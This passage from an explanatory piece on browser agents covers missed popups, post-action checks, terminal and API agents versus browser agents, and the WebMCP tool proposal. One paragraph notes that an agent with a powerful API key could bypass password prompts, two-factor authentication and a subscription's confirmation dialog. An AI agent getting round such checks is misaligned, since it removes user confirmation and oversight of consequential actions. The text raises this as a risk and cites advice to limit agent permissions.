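Letting the model request screenshots helps only if something prompts it to request one. If the lamp shop hasn't declared its consent banner as a dialog, nothing in the tree indicates a problem, so the model clicks the covered "Add to cart" button without requesting a screenshot. *Building Browser Agents* acknowledges that an agent may click behind an open dialog when the snapshot doesn't show which elements are in front.

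A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Let *u* be the share of popups that neither channel includes, such as native dialogs. Among the rest, let *t* be the chance that the text fails to reveal the popup and *v* the chance that a screenshot fails to, independently of the text. If the agent takes a screenshot in a share *s* of the cases where the text has failed, the chance of missing a popup is

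*u* + (1 − *u*)*t*(1 − *s*(1 − *v*))

With invented values of 5% for *u* and 10% for both *t* and *v*, the results are:

| Observation | Popups missed |
|---|---|
| Text only | 14.5% |
| Text, with a screenshot in half the cases that need one | 10.2% |
| Text and a screenshot at every step | 6.0% |

Most of the remaining 6% are native dialogs, which the agent can detect only through a dialog supervisor or a screenshot of the whole desktop. The real figure could be higher, because a model that receives both channels may rely on the text when the two conflict.

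Sending a screenshot at every step adds to the model's input. The software could instead send one only when needed, such as after a new page loads, when a hit test finds something in front of the target, or when an action doesn't have the expected effect.

### A check after each action

To detect that an action had no effect, the agent needs a clear expectation and a record of the earlier state. For the lamp shop, a full check could work like this:

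1. Before the click, the model writes down the expected change, which is that the number of items in the cart should go from 0 to 1.
2. The software records the current number, the page's address and the open tabs.
3. The software clicks and waits a few seconds for the number to change. If it does, the agent continues with the task.
4. If the number stays at 0, the software looks for an open dialog, a dialog that another program has just closed, and a new tab. It does this before running any script in the page, because an open native dialog would make the script hang.
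5. If it finds none of these, it runs a hit test on the button and takes a screenshot.
6. The model deals with the obstacle, confirms that the number is still 0, and clicks again if a second click can do no harm. If it might, the model looks for independent evidence, such as the order history, or tells the user what it couldn't confirm.

With the consent banner open, the hit test returns "We use cookies." The agent refuses the cookies and repeats the click, and the number changes to 1. In the earlier subscription example, step 4 would show that Playwright had dismissed the confirmation. The agent would then know why the account page looked the same, but another click could work only if the agent's software handled the next confirmation differently.

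The expected change has to describe the result of the task. "The page will change" is too weak, because a newsletter form that opens after the click would also meet that expectation. In *Building Browser Agents*, every tool call includes the model's assessment of its last action and a note of what to remember. One example note records that a confirmation page loaded with order number 12345, which is much better evidence than a report that the click worked. The notes are also necessary because the agent's software discards old snapshots, so the model can't go back to compare them.

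The same agent is instructed never to retry a failed action. Instead, it should work out the cause and try a fundamentally different approach, and if that fails too, reconsider the goal. These rules should prevent endless clicking, but taken literally they also forbid the right response to a popup, which is to close it and repeat the original click. A better rule would forbid repeating an action only while the cause of the failure remains.

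### What checking gains and costs

Checking results can greatly increase the share of long tasks an agent completes. In the earlier example, an agent that failed on 2% of pages completed about 67% of its 20-page tasks. Suppose a check catches 80% of those failures and the agent recovers from every one it catches. The failure rate per page then falls to 0.4%, and the agent completes 0.996²⁰, or about 92%, of the tasks.

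False alarms reduce the benefit of checking results. If the check wrongly flags 5% of successful actions, a 20-page task with one action per page will have about one false alarm. Usually the agent just looks at the page again, but if it responds by repeating an order that went through, it will buy the item twice.

How long a check takes and how much it costs depend on what performs it. On a shopping task in *Building Browser Agents*, the agent took 30 steps and 205 seconds and cost about 15 cents, or 6.8 seconds and half a cent per step. A separate model call of the same size after every step would roughly double both. Reading the cart number with ordinary code takes almost no time or money, and an assessment that the model includes in its next tool call needs no extra call. It therefore makes sense to let code do the routine comparisons and involve the model when one fails.

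Measured gains are harder to find. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, told their web agents to check the page after acting, but didn't run the same agents without that instruction. *Building Browser Agents* didn't separately test its rules for handling failures either. The closest comparison comes from Kara and colleagues, whose instruction to reload after a network error nearly doubled GPT-4o's success on WebArena but didn't help on REAL. That comparison tested one recovery step for a known fault, which is much easier than diagnosing an unknown one.

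Bechard and colleagues' records suggest that checks are most useful when an action fails without an error message. They also tested agents that work by typing commands, and looked at the errors those agents met on one business platform, ServiceNow. Error rates were similar in successful and failed tasks, so the agents generally recovered when a command returned an error message. They did much worse when nothing indicated a failure. In one type of task, an administrator had to switch to another user's account. The server answered the agent's request with code 200, which means success, but the switch never took effect, and the agent failed all of these tasks. Checking which user was logged in could have exposed the problem, although the agent would still have needed another way to make the switch.

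### Doing the task without a browser

An agent that types commands can avoid popups by sending requests to a site's application programming interface (API), which lets programs read and change the site's data. Bechard and colleagues compared this approach with two others on 729 tasks in three applications: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for managing code, and ERPNext for managing a company's sales and inventory.

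The terminal agent wrote its own commands and could store files. The web agent used Playwright, with accessibility snapshots and screenshots. The third agent could use only a fixed list of tools that other developers had built for each platform. The table gives each agent's success rate and average cost per task.

| Model | Fixed tools | Web browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
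| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

Three of the four models succeeded about as often with the terminal as with the browser. The terminal's main advantage was that it cost 56% to 87% less per task, depending on the model.

The experiment compares whole methods of working and doesn't report popups separately. One ServiceNow task, ordering an iPad, illustrates the differences. The web agent reached the right page but had trouble with an embedded frame and never completed the order. The agent with fixed tools had no tool for ordering, so it filed a support ticket instead. The terminal agent first made formatting mistakes and tried addresses that didn't exist, but it used the error messages to correct itself and placed the order.

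An agent didn't need a terminal to do well. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent that had a single tool for sending any request to the API completed 73.5% of the tasks at 15 cents each. Agents with the fixed tools did badly largely because 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks were impossible with those tools.

These results apply best to business software with a broad API. The researchers work for ServiceNow, which sells one of the three platforms, and they call most of the tasks simple. Lù and colleagues note that web APIs usually offer fewer actions than the page does, and that sites may refuse frequent requests. A person buying one lamp often has no API to use.

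An agent that avoids the page also skips its safeguards. Lù and colleagues warn that an agent with a powerful API key could bypass password prompts and two-factor authentication. In the subscription example, a direct request to the server would cancel the subscription without opening the page's confirmation. Bechard and colleagues recommend limiting what the agent's account may do, for instance by giving it read-only access when it only needs to look something up.

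### Where the browser was the better route

On GitLab, the web agent beat the terminal agent with all four models, by 1.7 to 10.1 percentage points. Some GitLab actions take one click on the page, while the API requires the agent to look up identifiers first.

The account-switching tasks on ServiceNow also favoured the browser. The switch depends on cookies in the browser session, and the web agent managed it in two clicks. Another 40 tasks required values from dashboard charts. The terminal agent had to recalculate each value from the underlying records, and rounding could make its answer differ from the chart. The web agent could read the chart directly but was no more accurate. ServiceNow's drag-and-drop workflow editor has no equivalent in the public API, so an agent needs the browser to use it, though none of the 729 tasks required the editor.

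On ServiceNow with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent solved 55 tasks that the web agent didn't, and the web agent solved 51 that the terminal agent didn't. Choosing the right agent for each task would have given a success rate of 89.1%, compared with less than 74% for either alone. That figure probably overstates what combining them can achieve, because taking the better of two runs raises the score even when both runs use the same agent.

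A hybrid agent with both tools fell well short of that ceiling. With Sonnet, it solved 72.1% of the ServiceNow tasks and made 82% of its tool calls in the browser, although it was instructed to prefer the terminal for data. It sometimes made 30 to 50 browser calls to set a filter that the terminal agent could set in a few requests. With Claude Opus 4.6, the hybrid solved 83.0%, compared with 79.1% for the terminal agent and 77.6% for the browser agent. Bechard and colleagues suggest starting with the API and opening the browser only for the kinds of task that need it.

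### Pages that offer tools to agents

Lù and colleagues propose that websites provide a separate interface for agents, which they call an agentic web interface. It would give the agent the information it needs without the clutter of the full DOM or the omissions of a screenshot. They say such interfaces should be standardised, safe, efficient to host and easy for developers to maintain. The interfaces should also give agents suitable representations of the page and keep people in control, for example by letting a user pause the agent and change the task. The paper doesn't include a prototype.

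WebMCP, a draft browser feature from engineers at Google and Microsoft, puts part of this idea into practice. A page registers some of its own functions as tools, and an agent in the browser can call them. The lamp shop could register one like this:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "add-to-cart",
  description: "Put a product in the shopping cart",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
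    properties: { product: { type: "string" } },
    required: ["product"]
  },
  async execute({ product }) {
    const count = await addToCart(product);
    return { content: [{ type: "text", text: `Items in cart: ${count}` }] };
  }
});
```

The agent reads the description, supplies the product's name and receives the new number of items. A consent banner over the button makes no difference, because the agent doesn't click the button. Native dialogs can still interfere, because the tool runs in the page. If `addToCart` calls `confirm`, the browser will open a dialog and pause the page as before.

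Farolino (2026), a Google engineer who works on the proposal, cites developers' studies in which WebMCP was three to eight times cheaper and four to five times faster than operating the page. The people making these comparisons often have a stake in WebMCP, and the figures don't measure the effect of popups separately.

Browser support is incomplete. On November 5, 2026, the unofficial guide *WebMCP* listed the feature as supported in ChatGPT's desktop app, experimental in Brave, and in origin trials in Chrome and Edge. An origin trial lets registered sites try an unfinished feature with real visitors. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* planned to end Chrome's trial with version 156 and estimated a full release in 157. Chrome Platform Status' *Chrome 158 Release Notes* (2026) scheduled version 158 for November 17, so site owners should check whether Chrome still requires registration.

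The guide describes the positions of Firefox and Safari as under discussion. Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext*, a page that tracks browser features, records a negative position from at least one browser vendor. This is probably Apple. In W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), members of the Technical Architecture Group, which reviews proposals for the web standards body W3C, described Apple's WebKit team as opposed. Google is working with Mozilla on changes that could win Firefox's support.

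### Objections to separate tools

Sites have to provide the tools themselves, and some may not want to. Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, contrasts Amazon, which sued Perplexity over an AI browser that shops for its users, with Shopify, which supports shopping by agents. Retailers like Amazon earn money from advertisements and extra offers on their pages, while Shopify's customers are the merchants. Similarly, a shop that opens a newsletter form to collect addresses has little reason to offer a tool that skips it.

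Coverage will therefore be uneven, even among sites that take part. Nabors notes that an agent learns about a page's tools only after opening the page, so it still needs ordinary browsing to reach the page and to do anything the tools don't cover. A tool may also omit information that a visitor would see. If the shop's page displays "Delivery delayed until March" but the cart tool returns only a number, the agent will order the lamp without knowing about the delay.

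Tools don't remove the need for checks or confirmation either. The WebKit team, quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, objects that an agent still has to interpret each tool's description and can't verify that the tool works as described. According to Nabors, the draft includes a method for pausing a tool to prompt the user with a question, but doesn't yet define how that method works. A tool that cancels a subscription has no standard replacement for the page's confirmation dialog.

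In an interim comment in October 2026, the W3C reviewers acknowledged that WebMCP addresses real problems of speed, cost and brittleness, but they worried that it could create functions only agents can reach. Some also feared that sites would put less effort into accessible pages. A Shopify developer had answered similar criticism in August by saying that better HTML alone couldn't describe everything a shop's tools do, such as searching its policies or managing orders.

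### What site builders can do now

The WebKit team would rather have sites fix the HTML and accessibility labels that people, screen readers and agents all share. For popups, developers can do this without waiting for WebMCP. The subscription page could replace its native confirmation with a dialog in the page:

```html
<dialog id="confirm-cancel" aria-labelledby="question">
  <p id="question">Cancel your subscription? Access ends today.</p>
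  <form method="dialog">
    <button value="keep">Keep subscription</button>
    <button value="end">End subscription</button>
  </form>
</dialog>
```

The page's script should open the dialog with `showModal()`, which makes the background inert, rather than `show()`, which doesn't. The question and both buttons then appear in screenshots and in the accessibility tree, and Playwright won't dismiss the dialog automatically. The button labels also avoid the confusion of a native dialog in which "Cancel" means keeping the subscription.

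A cookie bar that leaves the page usable shouldn't be modal, and a close button shown only as a cross needs a text label that software can read. Once the subscription has ended, text confirming this should stay on the page, since an agent can miss a notice that disappears after three seconds.
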